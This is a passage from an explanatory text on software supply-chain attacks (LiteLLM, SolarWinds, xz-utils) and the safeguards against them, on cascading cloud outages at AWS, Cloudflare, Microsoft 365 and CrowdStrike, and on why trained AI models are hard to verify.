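Trivy was compromised first, followed by Checkmarx, LiteLLM and Telnyx. But LiteLLM blamed Trivy, not Checkmarx, for its breach, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces both the LiteLLM and the Telnyx releases to a token exposed through Trivy. The three later compromises therefore look more like separate branches from Trivy than successive links in a chain.

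Trivy was also not a dependency of LiteLLM in the sense of the previous section. LiteLLM's makers ran it on their code but did not ship it, so an SBOM of what users installed would not have listed it. A user could have known every package in LiteLLM's closure without knowing that a scanner could access the password for publishing LiteLLM.

### Why a scanner held the keys

A security tool has to run close to the things it protects. Kiran Raj, a researcher at Endor Labs, says in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* that the environments where security tools run tend to hold valuable credentials, so whoever controls the tool gets broad access.

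LiteLLM's pipeline gave its scanner more access than it needed. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three contributing causes. All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment. The passwords for publishing releases were permanently stored there, where any step could read them. And the pipeline did not pin Trivy to an exact version, so it could pick up a new release without anyone deciding to. A scan needs access to the code but not to the PyPI password. If LiteLLM had kept that password out of the scanner's environment, the malicious Trivy release could still have run there, but it would not have given the attackers a way to publish.

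### How long the packages were available

LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes.

PyPI's timing is the most believable because it fits the discovery time of 11:48 reported by Integrity360. That was 69 minutes after the first upload, well after LiteLLM's 40-minute window would have ended. PyPI's figures imply a first report at about 11:58 and a quarantine at about 13:11.

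Even 40 minutes would have been enough to do great harm, because most installations are automatic. By PyPI's estimate, LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, and 40 to 50% of those installations take the newest version. At the March attack's average rate of roughly 780 downloads a minute, 40 minutes would have brought about 31,000 downloads. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious releases. A developer installing one of those packages could therefore have received a malicious release without ever having heard of LiteLLM.

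People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because its makers had pinned its dependencies. Anyone who had pinned an older version and did not update that day was also unaffected, though neither group had detected the compromise.

### Who noticed, and who could act

The first person known to have noticed the malware was McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, whose computer ran out of memory shortly after he started Python. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that this was an unintended side effect of the malware, so a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for longer. PyPI received 13 user reports in all.

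Anyone who compared the package on PyPI with the source code on GitHub could have noticed the problem earlier, because one contained code that was missing from the other. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) treats this mismatch as the warning sign, but few users check for it before installing a package. LiteLLM also had a little advance warning. Aqua published its first statement about Trivy on March 22, and Docker warned on March 23 that the bad images might have exposed credentials in users' pipelines. LiteLLM might have prevented the releases by replacing every credential the scanner could reach within a day or two. Only LiteLLM could have done this, though it is a lot to ask of a small company.

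LiteLLM's GitHub page, the usual place to raise the alarm, was unreliable. After FutureSearch's engineers opened a public report there, hundreds of automated accounts flooded it with comments, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). By 13:03 the owner's account had closed the report as "not planned". FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the account.

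PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM packages, which it could do without LiteLLM's cooperation. The Telnyx quarantine took longer, 3 hours and 42 minutes, although reports from people PyPI already trusted triggered it automatically. But removing a package does not recover what it has copied. A stolen credential keeps working until the organisation that owns it replaces it, and no one else can do that (SOCRadar, 2026). Many of those organisations first had to find out that they had installed LiteLLM.

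The number of organisations affected is uncertain. The security firm CloudSEK estimated from leaked material that the attack exposed close to 2,500 organisations and about 430,000 pipelines, but nobody has independently verified this. SOCRadar lists the second number as about 434,000 files from build pipelines, and one pipeline can leave many files. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) sets CloudSEK's estimate beside one by Hudson Rock, which linked a stolen archive of 153 gigabytes to 2,488 corporate domains. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence if both firms worked from the same material. Finding a company's domain in the archive also doesn't show that anyone later broke into that company.

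### The second LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the changes: releases went through a private repository, PyPI accepted them through trusted publishing (which needs no stored password), LiteLLM signed its Docker images, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. In describing the new pipeline, LiteLLM said it hoped users could be confident that releases were "safe and from us".

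On October 21, 2026, a malicious version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI and the Docker registries. It too stole credentials. This time the attack went through the project's own pipeline, which LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged had "built, signed and published" the release.

LiteLLM's first explanations changed during the investigation, and it asks readers to rely on the analysis it published on October 23. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which relays that analysis, someone at LiteLLM put a file containing the master key to an experimental service in a public repository on May 27. The team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the service and found a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The attacker used that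 token to take control of all of LiteLLM's repositories and obtain the tokens of two more engineers.

The rule that releases required the laptop in the office should have been the one remaining obstacle, but LiteLLM had relaxed it earlier that week so that two engineers could send out daily fixes. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release between them, so the attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.

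Requiring two approvals helps only to the extent that an attacker has to steal each engineer's credentials separately. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of losing any one engineer's credentials is one in 1,000. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing two particular engineers' credentials is one in a million. In October a single token led to the others, so the chance of losing both was close to the chance of losing the first.

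Security firms caught this release much faster than in March. Several spotted it within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). But it stayed on PyPI for about 1 hour and 40 minutes, and users downloaded it roughly 49,000 times. The bad Docker images stayed available even longer. Official images had been the safe choice in March, but this time they came from the same compromised pipeline as the package.

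Users may have become more careful by October. Help Net Security reports about 23 million weekly downloads for LiteLLM, or roughly 2,300 a minute. The October release was downloaded about 480 times a minute, a fifth of the normal rate, compared with nearly half in March. However, the counts come from different sources, and the disagreement over the March figures shows how much such counts can vary.

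### SolarWinds and xz-utils

Two earlier attacks happened at other points between author and user. SolarWinds, an American company, sells Orion, which organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers got into the machines that built Orion and changed the code during the build, so the company's stored source code showed nothing unusual. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it out as an ordinary update from March 2020. Nearly 18,000 customers may have installed an affected version. The security firm FireEye, itself a customer, found the problem that December while investigating a break-in on its own network. Of these cases, this is the closest to Thompson's compiler, because the official build process produced a compromised binary from clean source code.

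Somebody using the name Jia Tan compromised xz-utils, a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include, by gaining the trust of the volunteer who had maintained it for years. From 2021 Jia Tan contributed useful work, while other accounts pressed the tired maintainer to share his responsibilities. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases and hid a backdoor in two of them, in February and March 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz-utils and published his findings on March 29, before the releases had reached most stable versions of Linux.

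The project had given Jia Tan authority over its releases, and nobody had stolen that person's credentials. Every check on whether a release came from an authorised maintainer would have passed.

### What a signature proves

The most familiar safeguard is a digital signature. The signer uses a private key to compute a value from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the value fits the file. A successful check shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. To conclude that the file is safe, a user must also assume that only the right people had access to the key and that they knew what they were signing. The second assumption failed at SolarWinds, where the right people signed an update without knowing it contained malicious code. Even both assumptions together aren't enough if the signer is hostile, as Jia Tan was.

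A signature would have helped against the March LiteLLM packages, which did not come through LiteLLM's pipeline, but only if users had required one and LiteLLM had kept the signing key where the scanner could not read it. If LiteLLM had stored the key with its publishing passwords, the attackers could have taken it too.

Since November 2026, LiteLLM has used "keyless" signing for its images. The pipeline proves its identity to an outside service and receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, so there is no stored key to steal. But an attacker who can direct the pipeline, as one did in October, still gets a valid signature.

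Trusted publishing applies the same idea to uploads. The project tells PyPI which automated workflow, in which repository, may publish its package. When that workflow runs, PyPI gives it a token that soon expires, whereas a thief can use an ordinary PyPI token months after stealing it. LiteLLM and Telnyx both adopted trusted publishing after March. It would probably have stopped the March uploads if LiteLLM had also deleted its old tokens and kept the scanner out of the publishing job. It shows only that an upload came from the named workflow, so it could not distinguish the October release from a genuine one.

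### Building it twice

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. Several parties can then build the software separately and compare the results, so users don't have to trust a single builder. If an attacker who controls one build machine alters its binary, the other parties will see that it doesn't match theirs.

Building software from its source code and comparing the result with the released version would have exposed the altered Orion builds, but outsiders did not have Orion's source code. SolarWinds would have needed a second, separate build system to make the comparison, which is roughly what it set up afterwards. The same comparison would have caught both LiteLLM attacks. In October, the official source for version 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, so a package built from it would not have matched the one on PyPI.

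Many releases that no one has tampered with fail the same test. Build tools often add the time or a folder name to their output, so projects have to remove such differences before a mismatch can suggest tampering. Users also need to know which version of the source to start from. According to the release notes for LiteLLM's *v1.99.0*, the PyPI package and the Docker image came from two different versions of the source, which LiteLLM expected to work the same. A user who compared them could have found differences that had nothing to do with tampering.

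Reproducible builds do not rule out Thompson's attack, either. If every party uses the same altered compiler, their binaries will match, and all of them will contain the code it inserted. Wheeler's method addresses this by using a different compiler as a check.

For xz-utils, the result depends on whether the build starts from the release archive or the project's repository. Some of the malicious material was only in the archive, which Jia Tan published, and the rest was in the repository, disguised as test data. Building from the archive would have reproduced the attack. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed a difference, but the two routinely differed for harmless reasons, so it might not have alarmed anyone.

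### Signed records of how something was made

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of how, where and from what an artifact was made. The in-toto framework provides a common format for these statements. Each one identifies an artifact by its hash and contains a claim about it, for example that a certain machine built it from a certain version of the source. The project's owner can also sign a layout, a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which outputs must become the inputs of the next step. A user's software can then check the statements against the layout.

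SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets standards for how far a user can rely on a statement about how software was built. Level 1 requires only that the statement exist. At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs it, so the developer cannot easily forge it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps that the developer defines. These levels describe the build process and do not certify that the source code or its dependencies are safe.

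Help Net Security reports that in the October attack, the build records for LiteLLM's container image named the source repository as "Berri-AI/litellm". The genuine repository is "BerriAI/litellm", without the hyphen. The mismatch was evidence of the attack, but a person glancing at the record could easily miss the extra hyphen. A program that compared the name with the expected one before installing would have rejected the release.

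That program would need to get the expected name from somewhere the attacker could not change. If the name had been stored in LiteLLM's own repositories, the attacker could have edited it with the owner's stolen token. A layout signed with a key that the owner kept offline would have been safer, though the user would then be trusting the owner to protect that key.

The table shows whether each safeguard would have exposed or stopped the bad release, assuming that someone actually made the check.

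| Safeguard | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 | SolarWinds | xz-utils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Yes, if the scanner could not reach the key | No | No | No |
| Trusted publishing | Probably | No | Does not apply, as SolarWinds distributed its own updates | No |
| Independent rebuild | Yes | Yes, from the official source | Yes, but only SolarWinds had the source | Only if the builders started from the repository |
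| SLSA or in-toto records | Yes, as the valid record would be missing | Yes, if the user checked the source's name | Only if the altered machines could not write the record themselves | Probably not, as Jia Tan was an authorised maintainer |

The SolarWinds entry in the last row depends on which systems the attacker controlled. An isolated service that recorded the hash of every file going into the build could have shown that one file did not match the stored source. If the attacker had controlled that service, it would have signed a false record that passed every check.

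The safeguards are weakest in the xz-utils column because all four check whether a release matches what the project's authorised people intended, and the attacker was one of those people. Detecting the attack required someone to examine the change itself. A rule that a second maintainer must review every release might have helped, but for years xz-utils had only one maintainer.

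## How failures spread through shared online services

An attacker was behind each of those releases, but a supplier can also break its customers' systems by accident. The danger is greater when the component is an online service, because it runs on the supplier's machines. Customers cannot keep using an older working version, as a developer can with a package, and if the service stops, they all lose it at once.

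Suppose the transcription app's developer signs up with two speech-recognition services from unrelated companies, so that the app can switch if one goes down. The two may still rely on the same underlying services. To reach either one, the app must first look up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into the numbers that computers use, and both companies may pay the same firm to answer those lookups. Both may check passwords through the same login service, or use the same content delivery network, whose machines around the world pass on web traffic and filter out attacks. They may also rent servers in the same cloud region, a group of data centres in one area.

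Doug Jacobson, a computer engineer at Iowa State University, argues in IDM's *Why cloud service outages ripple across the internet* that DNS, login, email and security services have moved to a few global platforms over the past decade. The internet's designers had expected organisations to run these services locally, so that a failure in one place would not spread.

### What sharing does to the odds

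Suppose each speech service is down 0.1% of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time for 0.001 × 0.001, or one millionth, of the year, which is about 32 seconds.

Now suppose that both rely on one login service, which is down 0.05% of the time, and that each has enough faults of its own to bring its total back to 0.1%. Let s be the share of time that the login service is down, and p the share of time that each speech service is down for its own reasons. Then

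P(both down) = s + (1 − s)p².

Suppose the login service is down for a fraction s = 0.0005 of the year, and each speech service is down through its own faults for a fraction p very close to 0.0005. The login service alone then causes 4.38 hours of downtime a year, and coinciding faults in the two speech services add about eight seconds.

| | Independent services | One shared login service |
|---|---|---|
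| Downtime of each speech service per year | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Time both are down per year | 32 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| Chance that one is down when the other is | 0.1% | about 50% |

Each company's uptime record is the same in both columns, so the developer cannot tell from published figures which column applies to her. Adding a third speech service that uses the same login service would not change the 4.4 hours. She would do far better with a second service that is down twice as often but shares nothing with the first, because the two would fail together for about a minute a year.

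### How protective measures add to the load

In a cascading failure, one component's fault causes others to fail in turn. Measures that normally protect a service can drive this process, including failover, which moves work from a broken server to healthy ones. If ten servers each run at 80% of capacity and two fail, the other eight run at 100%. If a third fails, the load on the remaining seven rises to 114% of their capacity, and each further failure increases the load on the servers still running.

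Retries have a similar effect, because a program that gets no answer usually sends its request again. If programs retry up to three times, a struggling service may receive four times its normal number of requests. If a request passes through three layers of software and each layer retries three times, one click can produce 64 (4³) requests at the bottom. Waiting requests can overwhelm a service as soon as it returns, keeping it down even after engineers have repaired the original fault.

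### AWS, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its Northern Virginia region, which InfoQ (2025) calls its most popular, had service problems for about fourteen and a half hours, starting on the night of October 19, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* traces the problems to DynamoDB, a database service that customers use directly and that many other AWS services use to track their own operations.

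Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, and AWS software constantly updates the DNS records to direct traffic to machines with spare capacity. One program writes plans that list the machines to use. Three copies of a second program, in separate locations, apply the plans, so that updates continue if one copy fails. That night one copy ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it applied the plan, a newer one had taken effect, and it overwrote that one. Another copy was deleting old plans at that moment and deleted the plan that had just been applied. DynamoDB's regional address no longer pointed to any machines, and the software could not repair the record on its own.

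Engineers found the faulty record within 50 minutes and restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. They spent most of the remaining twelve hours restoring services that depended on DynamoDB. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, holds a short lease on each of its physical machines and needs DynamoDB to keep the leases current. Leases had been expiring while DynamoDB was down, and when it returned, EC2's management software tried to re-establish so many of them that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers cleared the backlog by limiting new work and restarting some of the machines that managed the leases.

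New servers then started without working network connections because the system that sets up the connections had its own backlog. Automatic health checks failed even on working equipment, so the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, took usable capacity out of service. Engineers restored that capacity by turning off automatic failover.

Virtual servers that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could use those copies. But some customers could not sign in to the AWS control panel even in regions that were working, because the login depended on Northern Virginia. For almost three hours they could not open a support case either. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account information returned invalid data, which caused the site to lock out legitimate users. AWS had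 designed the site to keep working if that system failed to respond, but had not designed it to handle invalid data.

People further downstream had fewer options. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the failure disabled the messaging service Signal for hours. Signal's users could switch to another messenger only if the people they wanted to reach also used it and it did not run on AWS.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

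Cloudflare runs a content delivery network that stands between its customers' websites and their visitors. On November 18, 2025, many of those visitors got an error page. Cloudflare (2025) traces the errors to a change it made at 11:05 UTC to the permissions on one of its databases. The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which went into a file that Cloudflare's bot-detection system uses to distinguish people from programs.

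The software that reads this file could handle at most 200 features, the individual traits on which the system bases its judgement. This limit had seemed ample because about 60 were in use. The new file had more than 200, and the software crashed. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled to exceed the limit.) Operators of malicious bots change tactics quickly, so Cloudflare refreshes the file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network. The same process spread the faulty file just as quickly.

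The engineers at first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because Cloudflare was updating the database one part at a time, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it ran on another company's equipment. This was a coincidence, but it made an attack seem more likely. Engineers put back an earlier version of the file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

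ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors the internet from outside, saw errors from servers that were failing to process requests, which suggested that the network connection was not the problem. This helped outsiders understand the failure but not repair it. Customers had to log in to Cloudflare's dashboard to change their settings, but the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for human visitors. Turnstile was down, so anyone not already logged in was locked out. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard for most of another hour.

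Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors, but the system gave every visitor a score of zero, which marked them as bots. Sites that blocked bots turned real people away, and their owners could mistake this for an ordinary drop in traffic.

Firms that could still redirect their traffic around Cloudflare had to weigh the risk of losing its protection against attacks. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for firms to ask afterwards, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent.

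When a shared service fails, customers may not know which company to contact. In February 2026, Cloudflare accidentally withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses that customers owned and used on its network. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites a ThousandEyes report that customers and service providers might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source of the problem.

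### Microsoft 365, November 2026

Microsoft 365, a package of email and office services, had an outage from 16:20 UTC on November 12, 2026 to 16:10 the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. It began in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, the email service. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a dormant Windows defect, specific to how Microsoft had configured those servers, and three conditions that together triggered the defect: reduced capacity, extra traffic from the Teams meetings and chat service, and peak hours in North America. Microsoft says the servers would have coped with all three conditions without the defect.

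Microsoft introduced the defect in a fix that it began installing in July. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* explains that load tests missed the defect because the test machines tended to be weaker models with fewer processor cores, and the defect is worse on machines with more. Microsoft keeps two separate gateway systems so that services can move between them. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams moved to the one that Exchange Online uses.

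Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was offline at the time. Microsoft's final report attributes this to planned maintenance, whereas Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge, had earlier blamed an unrelated issue from the day before. The lost capacity left each remaining server with about 16% more work, even before the Teams traffic. When some servers stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management sent their users to healthy servers, which made the healthy servers more likely to hit the same defect. In less than two hours, more than 80% of servers were unresponsive. Lamanna seems to apply that figure to the whole gateway, but El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*, which follows the final report, applies it to North America. Barriers between parts of the gateway should have contained the failure. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old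 bug behind global M365 outage* notes that Lamanna blamed the barriers' failure on "a separate issue" that he did not describe.

Microsoft took three hours to establish that servers were overloaded because other servers were unavailable, not because traffic had increased. Servers that came back were overwhelmed by waiting requests and failed again. The usual tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old, so engineers wrote a new update, which required two restarts of each server.

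Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* reports that Teams and several other services could switch away from the faulty gateway, but Exchange Online could not. Its customers could wait or find another channel, as Air India did by temporarily rerouting its email. Financial Express reports that British police forces could not receive online crime reports and that the National Pharmacy Association warned of delayed prescriptions, because the health service uses the same email system. Mail servers normally hold undelivered messages and try again later, which helped, and Exchange Online extended the retry period from 24 to 48 hours. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages.

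The outage also affected AI products, mainly through the connectors that let ChatGPT and Claude read a customer's Microsoft email, files and calendar. Europa Press' *ChatGPT y Claude presentan problemas para conectarse con Microsoft 365* (2026) reported that both connectors failed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could repair Microsoft's servers. Anthropic posted *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026) at 17:52 UTC, about an hour and a half after the outage began.

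On the morning of November 13, Claude also had login problems, which Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update* treats as separate from Microsoft's outage. If a customer's assistant failed to open her calendar that morning, either problem or both could have been the cause. Nothing in the companies' notices suggests that Microsoft's outage stopped the AI models themselves.

### A remote update to other people's computers

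A supplier can cause the same kind of widespread failure on machines that its customers own. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates over the internet. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed machines could not start properly to receive a fix, so staff had to repair them one by one.

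Some customers had kept to an older version of CrowdStrike's software as a precaution. Their setting covered the program but not the threat-detection data that CrowdStrike sent to it several times a day, and the fault was in the data. Although these customers owned the machines and seemed to control updates, they had no way to refuse this one.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in certain systems, however careful their operators are. He called these accidents normal because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare. His analysis began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small failures combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time.

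The theory rests on two properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part quickly reaches others, with little slack to absorb it. Perrow thought a dam was tightly coupled but simple, and a university was complex but loosely coupled. Nuclear plants have both properties, and he thought this put conflicting demands on the people running them. They need the freedom to improvise on the spot because the system is complex, but they also need to follow strict central procedures immediately because it is tightly coupled. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

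The AWS outage fits this theory well. Three copies of a program, run to make the system more reliable, interfered with one another, and the automatic failover later removed working capacity. AWS knew that other services relied on DynamoDB. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a failure in September 2015 that spread to some of them. But knowing about a dependency does not mean foreseeing the sequence of events that would empty a DNS record ten years later. Microsoft's outage also fits. It required a defect and three individually harmless conditions, and moving users to healthy servers spread the damage.

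Lorin Hochstein, an engineer who studies software incidents, comes to a similar view from practice. His *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software* (2026) lists overload, network faults and security systems that shut out legitimate users among the risks he expects never to go away. He has also conjectured that attempts to fix minor incidents often contribute to major ones.

The Cloudflare and CrowdStrike outages are weaker examples. In both cases, a program crashed on data it could not handle, taking down whatever relied on it. Perrow distinguished accidents like these, in which a component fails with foreseeable consequences, from those caused by unexpected interactions. Checking the file more strictly, or sending it to a few machines first, might well have prevented either outage. Tight coupling explains why the damage spread so widely, but Cloudflare had chosen much of that coupling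 for speed. Complexity mattered more in diagnosing the Cloudflare outage, because the alternating files and an unrelated status-page failure misled the engineers.

The theory is also hard to test. After almost any large failure, an investigator can find an unexpected interaction, and Perrow gave no measure of complexity that could be used to predict how often a given cloud service should fail.

### The reply from high-reliability research

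Beginning in the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant all did complex, tightly coupled work with few serious accidents. The researchers found that these organisations trained staff constantly, treated small errors as warnings, and kept spare people and equipment. In an emergency, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, so even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck could halt a landing. This answers Perrow's dilemma, because an organisation can follow central procedures in normal times and let people improvise when something goes wrong.

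On this view, the outages exposed practices that the companies could change. AWS had never fully rehearsed recovering its lease system and is now building tests for that recovery. Microsoft had tested on the wrong machines. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* reports that Microsoft plans smaller failure zones and a different response when Teams has trouble.

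Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He found Perrow's more convincing, partly because organisations often hid or played down their mistakes and so failed to learn from them. Cloud companies publish unusually frank reviews of their failures, but they decide what to include. AWS promises a public review only for failures with broad and significant effects on customers, so smaller failures that might have served as warnings can remain private.

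The high-reliability studies also looked at organisations whose members worked and trained together. An aircraft carrier's crew can rehearse for a fire on deck, whereas the pharmacists who waited for emailed prescriptions had no part in Microsoft's preparations. Better practice at Microsoft could make an outage less likely, but the pharmacists would still have no other way to receive the emails.

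### How many sites share the same providers

*Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (2020), by Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal, is probably the most thorough measurement of shared dependencies on the web. They examined how the 100,000 most popular sites depended on DNS, content delivery, and the certificate authorities that vouch for a site's identity. They called a dependency critical if the site had no alternative when the provider failed.

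About 89% of the sites had at least one critical dependency. The three largest providers of each service could affect between 50% and 70% of the sites. Some dependencies were indirect, as when a site's certificate authority itself relies on an outside DNS provider. Counting these indirect links increased the reach of some providers by up to 25 times. Kashaf and her co-authors also compared 2020 with 2016, when an attack on the DNS company Dyn made Twitter and many other sites unreachable. They found that dependence and concentration had, if anything, risen slightly.

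*Each at Its Own Pace* (2023), a later study by Rashna Kumar and colleagues, covered the 500 most popular sites in each of 50 countries. The share of critically dependent sites ranged from 5% for content delivery in Costa Rica to 60% for DNS in China. Despite this variation, which global rankings don't show, the market for these services was highly concentrated.

Both studies measured only what an outsider can detect, which would not include the database or cloud region a site relies on. On October 20, 2026, a power failure hit a Google data centre in London. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that it disrupted card payments and transfers across Europe for customers of Revolut, a financial app. A survey of Revolut's DNS and certificates could have missed its dependence on that data centre. The studies' figures therefore probably understate how much infrastructure popular sites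 share, although they are also several years old.

### Do large providers fail less often?

One defence of this concentration is that large providers run their services better than most customers could. A hospital with two technicians is unlikely to match Microsoft's engineers, spare capacity or round-the-clock monitoring. If that is right, a hospital that moves its email to a large provider has fewer outages, even though those outages now also affect the provider's other customers.

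Suppose 1,000 hospitals run their own email, and each system is down 0.5% of the time, independently of the others. On average five are down at any moment, and more than 20 are down for only about two seconds a year. Now suppose that all 1,000 move to one provider that is down 0.05% of the time. Every hospital's downtime falls by nine tenths, from about 44 hours a year to 4.4. But all 1,000 now lose email during the same 4.4 hours. (These figures are invented, and a real provider's outages often affect only some of its customers.)

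Whether the move is an improvement depends on what an outage disrupts. If it only delays each hospital's newsletters, the total delay matters most, and the provider is clearly better. If hospitals cope with outages by sending urgent work to their neighbours, simultaneous outages are much worse, because the neighbours' systems are down too. A hospital that compares only its own downtime before and after the move will miss this risk.

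Good evidence on outage rates is scarce because an organization that runs its own systems, such as a hospital with its own mail server, seldom publishes a report when they fail for an afternoon. Jacobson cites industry data suggesting that outages may be getting rarer but more expensive. Data from one tracker suggest they are becoming more frequent, at least at the largest providers. According to Financial Express, it recorded 62 major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare from January 2020 to November 10, 2026. Of these, 18 were in 2026, and the other 44 were spread over the previous six years, or about seven a year.

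The count does not show that these providers became less reliable for a typical customer, because they also grew over those years, and a company with more data centres has more places where something can fail. The 2026 total includes drone strikes on AWS sites in the Gulf and several power and cooling failures, which could also have hit a hospital's own server room. The count also does not measure how often the systems these providers replaced would have failed.

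## Why trained models cannot be checked the way code can

A trained model can contain a fault introduced by one of its suppliers and still work normally on everything its users try, whereas an email outage is obvious to everyone who tries to send a message.

Cesarano and Monperrus attribute the difference to what the files contain. Scripts, settings and prompts are symbolic artifacts, in which someone has written down what the system should do, so an engineer can read them and compare two versions line by line. A trained artifact is a model, or something made from one, that stores its behaviour in learned numbers called weights. Even an expert cannot read weights this way.

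### From raw data to a compressed model

A model may go through several steps before it reaches a product, often at different organisations.

| Step | What it adds | Record it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and cleaning data | Text or images, the labels people attach to them, and decisions about what to drop | Sources, dates, filter settings and a fixed snapshot of the dataset |
| Training a base model | General abilities, and anything else the data taught | A log of the data version, settings, software and hardware |
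| Fine-tuning | Skill at a narrower task, learned from a smaller dataset | A similar log that also names the exact base model |
| Merging | A blend of several models' weights, with no further training | The source models and the share of each |
| Distillation | Behaviour that a "student" model learns by imitating a "teacher" model | The teacher, the student's base model and the teacher's outputs |
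| Compression | Less precise weights, which need less memory | The original model and the compression method |

When the transcription app's developer fine-tunes the language model, she can either change all its weights or freeze them and train a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter works reliably only with the exact base model she trained it on. Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. The compressed model often keeps the original's name, although it may do worse on tasks that need precise arithmetic.

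The last column lists what makers could record about their models, though many don't record it. An engineer who loses the log of an ordinary software build can run the build again, but nobody can reconstruct a training run afterwards. The maker's log is therefore the only full account of where the weights came from. According to research that Cesarano and Monperrus cite, this information is incomplete for many models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

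### The four gaps

Cesarano and Monperrus identify four properties that engineers expect of ordinary software and that AI systems mostly lack: verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability.

An artifact is verifiable if anyone can independently check that it is what its producer claims. Reproducible builds make this possible for ordinary software, but they do not work for training, partly because computers round numbers. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits. It adds 100 + 0.4 and gets 100, then adds another 0.4 and still gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. The processors in a training run do not always add their numbers in the same order, and the small differences grow over millions of steps. Faithfully repeating the same training procedure can therefore produce different weights.

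If an attacker breaks into a company's training machines and alters the model, the company may unknowingly sign and publish the result. A customer's copy will have the right hash, because the hash authenticates only the file, not the process that made it. An auditor who repeats the training on clean machines will get a different file, but she would have got one even without the attack, so the difference isn't evidence of tampering. Developers can sometimes make training exactly repeatable by forcing much of the arithmetic into a fixed order, though this slows training. But an outside auditor seldom has the same machines and data, or the money to repeat a large training run.

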